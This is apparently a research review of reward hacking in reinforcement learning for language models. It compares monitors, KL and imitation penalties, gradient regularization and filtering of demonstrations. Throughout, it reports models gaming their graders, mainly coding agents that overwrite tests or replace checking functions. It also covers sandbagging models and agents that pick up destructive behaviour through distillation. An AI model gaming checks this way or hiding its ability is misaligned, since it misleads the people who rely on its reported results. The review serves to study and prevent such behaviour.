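### What may not carry over to language agents

A coding agent's exploit can leave most of its work unchanged, unlike a visual style, which affects the whole image or video. The agent could write code just as the demonstrators did and then add one command that overwrites the tests, perhaps only on problems it can't solve. The SFT loss would then barely rise, so it would give little warning of the exploit and do little to discourage it. Unlike DDRL's video model, agents also often train on tasks that have no demonstrations.

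Looking real is part of the goal for most videos, so a loss that pulls the model toward real videos directly serves the true reward. An imitation loss serves it less directly in code generation, because a correct program can look different from the demonstrated one.

The case against reverse KL may also be weaker for language models. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that an exact KL penalty needs the probabilities of finished images, which are unreliable in flow models, close relatives of diffusion models. A language model gives the exact probability of every token it writes, which removes this estimation problem, but the reference model can still assign misleading probabilities in situations it never saw in training.

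GARDO's approach would need other scores that the exploit doesn't raise. For images, general preference models already provide them. For a coding agent, a hidden set of tests could provide such scores, as long as the agent can't overwrite those tests too.

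## Reward hacking by language models under different constraints

Several teams have trained language models on rewards that the models could game, while separately measuring whether they did the task. These experiments test restraints such as a penalty on what the model writes, a penalty on how it behaves under a different prompt, or a limit on how its weights can change, but none adds an ordinary imitation loss to the RL stage. The results still help to judge the imitation loss, because they show what a restraint has to do to stop gaming and when it lowers accuracy.

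With no restraint, gaming can take over quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained two fine-tuned models with GRPO against a flawed verifier, using only 320 responses per run. In one, the verifier accepted 69.5% of answers before RL and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. In the other, correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Gaming was already common in both models before RL, when more than half of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. But a model that almost never games at the start can end up gaming about as much.

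### A loophole in a coding environment

In *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025), the language model Qwen3-4B was trained on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A flaw in the grader let a program replace the function that checked it. The prompt gave that function's name but didn't mention the flaw.

Before training, the model tried to replace the check in 0.09% of its answers. Each update used 256 rollouts, so at that rate an attempt appeared about once every four updates. This was enough for every run to switch to gaming within 80 to 100 updates. On held-out problems, the trained models gamed the check 79% of the time, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the check. The same training without the flaw produced almost no gaming.

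The researchers then added monitors that flagged gaming during training. They either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for passing or left the flagged rollouts out of the update, which they call screening. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept gaming near zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the flaw. With screening, however, attempts to replace the check kept growing, even though no successful case of gaming contributed to an update. Screening, which only withheld the reward for gaming, was less effective than the penalty, which made gaming less likely.

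With a penalty from a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the gaming rate averaged 15% because one of three runs learned the exploit. Another monitor, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), was right only 80% of the time but eliminated gaming. Most runs either avoided gaming altogether or had gaming rates of 40% to 60%, so an experiment with one run per method could easily rank the methods wrongly.

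A penalty can fail because it is too small on average. If it only cancels the reward for passing and the monitor misses one in ten cases of gaming, gaming still earns a tenth of that reward on average, more than a failed honest attempt earns. The imitation loss can also fail if its weight λ is below a similar threshold.

The monitors' accuracy also fell by about 16 points in runs where the model ended up gaming, but there were too few such runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitors. A related paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds an environment of medical conversations in which the reward partly favors flattery. It reports that models trained with the best interventions matched those trained without a loophole, but that imperfect monitors and variation between runs remain a problem.

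### When honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the tests for LeetCode problems. Both models began by rewriting the tests, but mostly failed because their programs couldn't pass even the rewritten versions. After about 10 updates, they tried to solve the problems honestly. From about update 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time with checks that always passed.

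Whether and when the models returned to gaming depended on how much reward they earned from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi kept finding honest solutions and never returned to gaming, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, did return to it. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner gaming returned in both models.

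This fits the earlier analysis of the reward gap. It also means demonstrations could reduce gaming merely by making the model better at the task. An SFT stage before RL might provide that benefit just as well as a persistent imitation loss would.

### A penalty under a different prompt

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* used the environment from *Steering RL Training* to test persona-preserving regularization (PPR). During RL, Qwen3-4B solved problems under a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that described it as an expert programmer. PPR also had the model answer with no system prompt, and penalized it for moving away from its initial behavior there:

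$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta;s_{\text{train}})+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_0,x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_0,x,y)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_0,x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here s_train is the programmer prompt, s₀ is the default with no system prompt, and π₀ is the model before RL. The researchers set w to 0.05 and compared PPR with an ordinary KL penalty of the same weight, applied under the programmer prompt. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes the loophole and permits the model to use it. They hoped the model would then game only when it had permission.

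The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved under four system prompts. The number in parentheses is the percentage of answers that gamed the grader without solving the problem.

| Training | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Gaming forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 38.0 (0.0) | 43.3 (0.0) | 37.3 (0.0) | 39.3 (0.0) |
| GRPO | 45.4 (49.8) | 43.3 (41.8) | 43.3 (54.7) | 44.0 (53.6) |
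| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 (0.0) | 42.0 (0.0) | 38.9 (0.0) | 39.6 (0.0) |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1 (42.7) | 40.0 (23.3) | 39.6 (45.1) | 37.8 (39.1) |
| GRPO with PPR | 44.2 (0.2) | 45.1 (0.0) | 42.7 (0.0) | 44.9 (0.0) |

Averaged over the four prompts, GRPO raised accuracy by 4.5 points, GRPO with the ordinary penalty by 0.8, and GRPO with PPR by 4.7. The differences in gaming are far too large to be due to chance. The differences in accuracy are less certain, because there were only 150 test problems and three runs per method, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 6.3 points. The table includes only one weight for the ordinary penalty, and a smaller weight might have kept more of the accuracy gain without allowing gaming.

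GRPO's accuracy and gaming rates add up to between 95% and 98% under three of the four prompts. The model apparently solved the problems it could and gamed nearly all the rest. Its accuracy was no lower than before RL under any prompt, so this would not count as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. An imitation loss would have to work on the problems the model can't solve, and those need demonstrations from a person or a stronger model because the model has no correct solutions of its own to imitate.

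### Did the penalties make gaming unprofitable?

A rough calculation suggests that the ordinary KL penalty was too small to offset the gain from gaming. Passing was worth 3 points, and the untrained model passed 38% of the time under the programmer prompt, so always gaming would have scored about 1.9 points more than honest work. Even if the initial model produced a successful exploit only once in a million answers, switching to it completely would add 13.8 nats of KL, which is a penalty of 0.7 points at a weight of 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the gain to about 1.3, but this is still larger than the penalty.

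The penalty therefore probably worked by slowing learning in general, as the small accuracy gain suggests, so the model did not learn the exploit within 200 updates. It might have done so in a longer run.

PPR puts even less direct pressure on gaming, because a policy that gamed only under the programmer prompt would receive the full reward without penalty. The researchers suggest that PPR makes gaming less likely under every prompt, which gives RL fewer chances to sample and reinforce the exploit. Even at a weight of 0.01, gaming stayed at or below 0.7% under the four prompts in the table, but it reached 7.6% under a prompt that described the loophole and permitted its use.

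This protection fails if the model learns to treat the two prompts differently, and supervised experiments in the same paper show that it can learn to do so. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of gaming under a "helpful assistant" prompt and tried to preserve the default behavior with either a forward-KL penalty toward the initial model or replay. For replay, they sampled answers from the initial model without a system prompt and trained on these alongside the new examples. Replay is therefore an imitation loss on the model's own earlier answers.

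| Training on examples of gaming | Qwen3-4B, training prompt | Qwen3-4B, other prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, training prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 69.0% | 69.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Forward KL | 74.2% | 10.7% | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| Replay | 85.1% | 9.2% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Both methods kept most of the gaming from spreading to prompts that neither had covered, so an imitation loss can have effects well beyond its own examples. But neither reduced gaming under the prompt used to teach it. Supervised training on gaming is a harsher test than RL, where the model has to discover the exploit first. The researchers did not try replay during RL. PPR preserves the initial model's behavior without demonstrations of the task.

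### Exploits that work on one problem or on all

A reference penalty can also lower accuracy when training without it would have reduced gaming. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reports this effect in a setting small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied pairs of digits from 2 to 9, giving 64 problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

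Before RL, the model was correct 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, RL reduced that 13% to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, 16% of accepted answers were wrong after RL, and accuracy reached only 84%. Across the ten runs in this condition, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56%. In a version that trained with GRPO on sampled answers, as language model developers do, the share of wrong answers rose by 66 percentage points.

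This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. When the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, training lowers that answer's probability on the others too, including the problem where it earns reward. Accepting the answer likewise raises its probability on every problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

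Overwriting a test file works on every problem, so it resembles the shared wrong answer. This resemblance supports the earlier suggestion that such an exploit has an advantage over honest solutions, and it affects which flaws designers should fix first. Li and colleagues compared removing one shared wrong answer with removing the same number of scattered ones. At the higher of two learning rates, accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the shared answer than after removing the scattered ones.

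A reference penalty interferes with this process. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer to a problem by the same factor, so correct and wrong accepted answers keep the ratio they had in the reference. If the reference assigns 40% to the correct answer and 5% to the accepted wrong one, one in nine accepted answers is wrong at any penalty strength β. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a penalty of β = 0.3 eliminated the reduction in gaming and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

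This result differs from the coding example, where the penalized optimum gamed more as β fell, because that example treated honest work as a single action. A model can't choose to write only programs that pass, but in the multiplication task every answer is a separate action and the model can learn the right one for each problem.

An imitation loss on correct answers would not preserve the reference's ratio, since it raises the probability of only the correct answers. Li and colleagues did not test such a loss. Their results also depend on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, even wrong answers that earned reward on only one problem became more common. They had already taught the model the wrong answers through supervised training, so it did not have to discover them.

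### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

How much a reference penalty harms performance also depends on how easily the model can game the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two different rewards. One checked the final answer with a fixed rule. The other came from a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The trained models could fool this judge with unusual formatting. The table shows accuracy measured by the rule.

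| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| GRPO with gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and did not help the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy without the penalty but improved by 18 points with it. Developers who tested the penalty only with a reliable verifier would have good reason to drop it, and would then lack it when they switched to a judge.

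Gradient regularization, the method that did best in all four columns, doesn't compare the policy with a reference at all. It maximizes

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where J is the average proxy reward and γ is a weight. A large gradient means that a small change to the model's weights would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that gaming often sits on such sharp peaks, because a wrong answer fools the judge only with particular formatting, while a correct answer stays correct when the wording changes a little. In their runs without regularization, the gradient grew as gaming began. The method needs a second gradient calculation for each update, but generating the responses takes so much longer that total training time rises by only about 1%.

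They also trained models to follow instructions, starting from SFT and using a learned reward model. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the win rate against reference answers was 26.3% after SFT, 44.2% after RL without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. They tuned the strength of each regularization method and stopped every run early based on its win rate in training. The KL penalty still beat unregularized RL at all three model sizes, so its benefit here went beyond that of early stopping, unlike in OpenAI's scaling-law experiments.

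Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy also helped. On a summarization task where a larger reward model served as the true reward, this raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, replacement has the same effect on the optimum as lowering β, the drawback Zhu and colleagues identified for image models. But lowering β alone did not match these results. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the flatter regions that training settles into before each replacement.

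Gradient regularization can fail to prevent an exploit that is flat, as the researchers acknowledge. Overwriting the tests might well be a flat exploit, because it earns full reward whatever the rest of the program looks like. The researchers' theory also assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have.

### Restricting how the weights can change

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularization on another exploit and found that it only delayed gaming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured the true reward without the loophole. With plain RL, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 updates.

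Their own method, trusted-direction projection, uses examples of good behavior in an unusual way. It first trains the model briefly on clean supervised data and records how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition then finds the K main output directions of that change, u₁ to u_K, and their sizes, σ₁ to σ_K. During RL, the method replaces each gradient G with

$$G'=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,u_iu_i^{\top}G,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j}$$

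If K is 2 and the sizes are 3 and 1, the update keeps 75% of the gradient's component along the first direction, 25% of its component along the second, and nothing else. The supervised loss is off during RL, but the directions obtained from it still determine how the weights can change.

The idea came from comparing a run with reward hacking to one without it. Deng and colleagues measured how similar the main direction of change after 20 updates was to the main direction after 80, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the run without reward hacking and about 0.2 lower in the run with it.

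The table shows the true reward at its peak and after one and two passes through the training data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is another method that favors flat regions.

| Training | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
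| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The peaks are close together, so the projection's main benefit was to preserve the true reward, which the other methods lost completely. It is less clear how long this benefit lasts. With K = 1, the proxy reward had not reached the level of the gaming runs after 400 updates, but the paper describes K = 5 and K = 10 as free of gaming only up to 200. Judging by the batch size, two passes are about 190 updates, so the last column may stop just before gaming begins.

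The projection also used clean supervised examples, which the other methods did not have. Deng and colleagues, who describe their study as preliminary, did not include a run that used the same examples for SFT before plain RL, or one that kept the supervised loss on throughout. Those two runs would have come close to comparing sequential and persistent imitation.

### The comparison that is still missing

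No published experiment appears to have trained the same SFT model on a gameable reward both with and without an ordinary imitation loss. The closest is the Countdown-Code experiment by Damani and colleagues, which used a discriminator instead.

Their paper gives two further reasons to think an imitation loss might do less well. When they added the discriminator's score to the test reward instead of multiplying the two, a gamed answer could still earn reward for passing, as it would under an imitation loss. They also think their KL penalties failed because KL works token by token, and a gamed answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. An imitation loss is also a sum over tokens, so it may have the same problem, whereas the discriminator judges the answer as a whole.

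Their story-writing experiment also used the same SFT model and human demonstrations for both methods. The reward came from a language model that compared each story with a human one, and a stronger model with different instructions did the final evaluation. SFT followed by RL won slightly more of these final comparisons than the discriminator method, so they gave no sign that RL had gamed the weaker judge. However, more than half of the stories from SFT followed by RL had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. A larger KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate. The discriminator's benefit here was thus to preserve variety that neither judge rewarded, rather than to prevent a model from winning with bad stories.

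In a third experiment, on fixing bugs, RL with test results as the reward taught the model to rewrite whole programs, although it was instructed not to. With the discriminator, the model passed about as many tests and made small edits like those in human fixes. But the RL-only model never trained on the human fixes, so this comparison shows the value of having demonstrations at all.

The missing experiment would require little compute or new code. A run in the LeetCode environment takes about three hours on four GPUs, and the existing replay code can already train on fixed answers alongside another objective. Researchers would mainly need to replace the replayed answers with correct solutions and fine-tune the model on those solutions before RL.

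## What the demonstrations contain and what they leave out

The missing experiment would need demonstrations without specification gaming. Developers often have a stronger model write solutions and keep the ones that pass the tests. If the tests have a flaw, this filter also keeps solutions that exploit it, and the imitation loss then trains the model to do the same.

### A few gamed solutions among thousands

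Khalifa and colleagues saw this happen in Countdown-Code. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. When o4-mini couldn't solve a problem, it sometimes rewrote the check to always pass. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, fewer than 200, had gamed the test.

Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to game through RL alone, so Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their other six models on o4-mini's solutions and ran RL again. All six still almost never gamed when RL began. During RL, gaming rose to 80–90% of attempts in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In a final test with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B gamed 96.3% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B never gamed for a sustained period.

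Another run suggests that the gamed solutions in the SFT data caused the gaming. Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B. Gaming stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. However, this model had not gamed after RL alone either, so the clean data may simply not have introduced the exploit.

The demonstrations also influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overwrote the checking function, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to game through RL alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B gamed the visible tests in other ways, such as returning the exact values they expected. Of its answers that passed those tests, 3% gamed them before training and 38% did after SFT and RL.

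To separate the effect of the share of gamed solutions from that of the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues also built SFT sets of exactly 2,000 solutions each, with 5%, 10% or 20% gamed. The table shows roughly where gaming leveled off during RL.

| Model | 5% gamed | 10% or 20% gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45% to 52% |

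With Llama-3.2-3B, a higher share of gamed solutions only made gaming start sooner. This model gamed far more after training on 100 gamed solutions among 2,000 than after training on nearly 200 among 15,599. The share therefore seems to matter more than the number, although the larger set also contained more honest solutions. Qwen2.5-3B had gamed about 60% of the time after RL alone, so SFT on data that was 95% honest may have reduced its gaming.

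### Keeping the loss on contaminated data

SFT ended before RL began in all these runs, so they don't show what a persistent imitation loss would have done. That loss would have kept pushing the model toward the honest solutions, but also toward the gamed ones.

In the earlier two-action example, where honest attempts earn 0.6 and gaming earns 1, suppose that a share c of the demonstrations games the tests. Gaming is then a demonstrated action, and the two probabilities at the optimum satisfy

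$$\frac{\lambda(1-c)}{\eta-0.6}+\frac{\lambda c}{\eta-1}=1$$

where the second fraction is the gaming rate. At λ = 0.4, the smallest weight that eliminates gaming with clean data, this rate works out to √c, or 11% when 1.2% of the demonstrations are gamed.

| Imitation weight λ | Clean data | 1.2% gamed | 5% gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 11% | 22% |
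| 1 | 0% | 2% | 8% |

No weight on the imitation loss brings the rate of gaming below the share of demonstrations that contain it. Contaminated demonstrations matter most at weights that would otherwise keep gaming low. They make little difference when the weight is small, because the model games most of the time anyway. Even so, every gaming rate in the table is below the 100% that a sequential pipeline would reach at its optimum.

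A sequential run can avoid specification gaming by chance if the model never discovers the exploit. A persistent imitation loss on contaminated demonstrations removes that protection because it keeps training the model to imitate the exploit. If the model games in 1.2% of rollouts, about one in eleven groups of eight rollouts will contain the exploit, and RL can reinforce it.

The average share of gamed solutions also doesn't show which problems they come from. Suppose a teacher attempts a hard problem 100 times, solves it 10 times, overwrites the tests 10 times and honestly fails 80 times. Keeping only the attempts that pass leaves 20 demonstrations, half of them gamed. On a problem where every remaining demonstration is gamed, the reward and the imitation loss both favor gaming, so a larger λ makes the gaming worse.

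### Honest answers that still teach gaming

Researchers have also deliberately fine-tuned models on gamed solutions. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset mostly of such examples. Its tasks are harmless, and each prompt reveals a flaw in the grading. One prompt, described in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asks for a thank-you note that will be scored by counting phrases like "grateful". Taylor and colleagues report that learning to game these tasks generalized to other misaligned behavior.

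Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that returned the expected value for one visible test and failed on other inputs. The model learned to do the same on new problems. This happened much less with inoculation prompting, where the training prompts asked for code that works only on the visible test. With the best two of four such prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was gamed.

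This gives developers a way to use contaminated demonstrations they can't clean, but it is not reliable during RL. It failed in the LeetCode experiments with Qwen3-4B, although gaming nearly disappeared in Countdown-Code once Khalifa and colleagues removed the request.

Removing every gamed answer may not be enough either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one wrong test. They used a system prompt to urge the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing the wrong one, and the model special-cased it 28% of the time. They then filtered out the dishonest solutions with a language model judge and checked the results by hand, leaving 146 honest examples.

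Fine-tuning the model on these examples with the original system prompt reduced gaming. Fine-tuning without the prompt raised gaming above its level before training, even though every final answer in the data was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of it mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. An imitation loss applies to every token, so it trains the model to reason this way as well as to give the honest answer.

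The same data increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the system prompt led to more gaming than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues did not fine-tune on the answers alone, which would test their explanation directly. They also doubt that this mechanism explains gaming in today's leading models.

A model can also learn unwanted behavior from data that looks clean. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student agents on filtered records from teachers that tended to take destructive actions. The students' rate of unsafe behavior rose by 34 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points higher than a control's in another, with large differences between runs. Neither keyword filtering nor a separate auditing model prevented this. The paper therefore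 recommends testing how teachers and students behave, as well as inspecting the data.

### Checking where gaming pays most

A stricter test can still remove the obvious cases. This is easy in Countdown-Code because a program can compute the true reward. Filtering the demonstrations requires this check only once, before training, whereas optimizing the true reward directly would require it for every rollout. In most real tasks, a strict check takes a lot of work, so developers have to choose what to examine.

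Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice during RL in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They started from models that gamed in about a quarter of their rollouts, and limited a strict verifier to checking about 30% of the rollouts that passed the ordinary tests. The reward for an honest failure was halfway between the reward for a pass and the lower reward for a rollout caught gaming.

In GRPO, gaming has the largest effect when few other rollouts pass. In a group of 16, a single passing rollout gets an advantage of 3.75, but if 12 pass, each gets only 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first. In the LeetCode environment, this brought gaming close to zero within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left gaming at 36% to 52%.

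The same priority would make sense for demonstrations, since o4-mini gamed problems it could not solve. A developer who can check only some of the data should probably start with the problems the teacher passes least often. But this would leave some hard problems with no demonstrations.

### Tasks and situations without demonstrations

On a prompt with no demonstration, an imitation loss can help only if what the model learned on other prompts carries over. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes a case where good training did not carry over. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written principles, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, partly through SFT on questions where the principles applied. They then ran RL in programming environments that could be gamed. Without the training in principles, the model's gaming rate on impossible programming tasks rose from 3%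 to 38%. The models with that training also learned to game, although they still gamed less than the original model on the short writing tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*.

Continuing to train on the principles during RL did not reduce gaming in the programming tasks. This training used a judge's reward rather than an imitation loss, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result suggests that continued training on one kind of task may do little to reduce gaming in another.

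A model can reach situations that the demonstrator never faced, even on a task that has a demonstration. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this in agents that fix software bugs over as many as 80 turns. It compared two models trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions with Claude itself, using numerical representations of everything that had happened up to each turn. The difference between the models' histories and Claude's grew sharply between turns 10 and 30 and kept growing after that. Demonstrations may therefore give little guidance late in a long task, when an agent that has failed to find an honest solution might start looking at the tests.

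A classic remedy is DAgger, in which the teacher shows what it would do in situations the student reaches. In theory, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error of ordinary imitation but only doubles the error with DAgger. Li, Qiang and colleagues (*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, 2026) randomly chose whether a student or a larger teacher acted at each turn of a software task, picking the student more often as training went on. They recorded the teacher's choice at every turn and trained the student to imitate it. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 23.4% after SFT on the teacher's own solutions.

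Lauffer and colleagues let the student start and had the teacher take over partway through. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 961 such takeovers and 2,000 full teacher solutions gave a 40.0% success rate on the same benchmark, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 full solutions. They had first removed the 3.6% of takeovers in which the agent repeated itself excessively. Including these lowered the success rate to 36.4%, even though they had all passed the tests.

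Both experiments counted a task as solved when the tests passed, so they don't show whether fresh corrections reduce gaming. Corrections seem well suited to reducing it, because a teacher could demonstrate an honest next step just when the student is about to overwrite a test. But a teacher that takes over from a stuck student is in the kind of situation where o4-mini gamed. The teacher's corrections could contain more gaming than its complete solutions, and would need the same strict filtering.

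Using the teacher only to score the student's work carries another risk. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher's probabilities serve as the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that in one setting the teacher gave high scores to rare, degenerate responses, and that training then made these responses common. DAgger avoids this problem because the student imitates what the teacher writes.

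### Demonstrators weaker than the learner

As models improve, the available demonstrators may be less capable than the model being trained. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) notes that pure imitation cannot exceed the demonstrator's performance, and its method adjusts the influence of demonstrations according to how good they appear to be. When the reward is flawed, this adjustment has the same weakness as the Q-filter.

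A fixed imitation weight can also preserve the demonstrator's errors. If a weak demonstrator gives wrong answers half the time and these earn no reward, the lower bound from the one-prompt example implies that they still make up at least 14% of the policy's output at λ = 0.4. Developers could avoid this by filtering out the errors, but a weak supervisor often can't recognize them.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested weak supervisors on models that researchers had trained to perform below their real ability on tasks in mathematics, science and competitive programming. According to a summary by MATS, a research training program, RL alone almost always led to reward hacking, and SFT alone did not restore full performance when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers May Have Found a Way to Stop AI Models*,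 SFT on the supervisor's demonstrations followed by RL recovered 88% to 99% of full performance.

Weak demonstrations moved the models away from their bad starting behavior, and RL then took them beyond the demonstrators without ending in widespread gaming, which is a point in favor of the sequential pipeline. But the models already had the ability they were hiding, so weak demonstrations may help less when a model has to learn something new. The method also depended on the models being unable to tell training from later use.

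Another approach transfers a weaker model's improvement instead of its behavior. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a small model with RL and compares its token probabilities before and after. The logarithm of the after-to-before ratio is the reward for a stronger model, computed on text the stronger model generates. The stronger model can improve without copying the small model's mistakes, but the method also transfers whatever the small model learned from its reward. If RL raised the small model's probability of a test-overwriting token from 0.001 to 0.5, the stronger model would get a reward of about 6.2 for producing that token.
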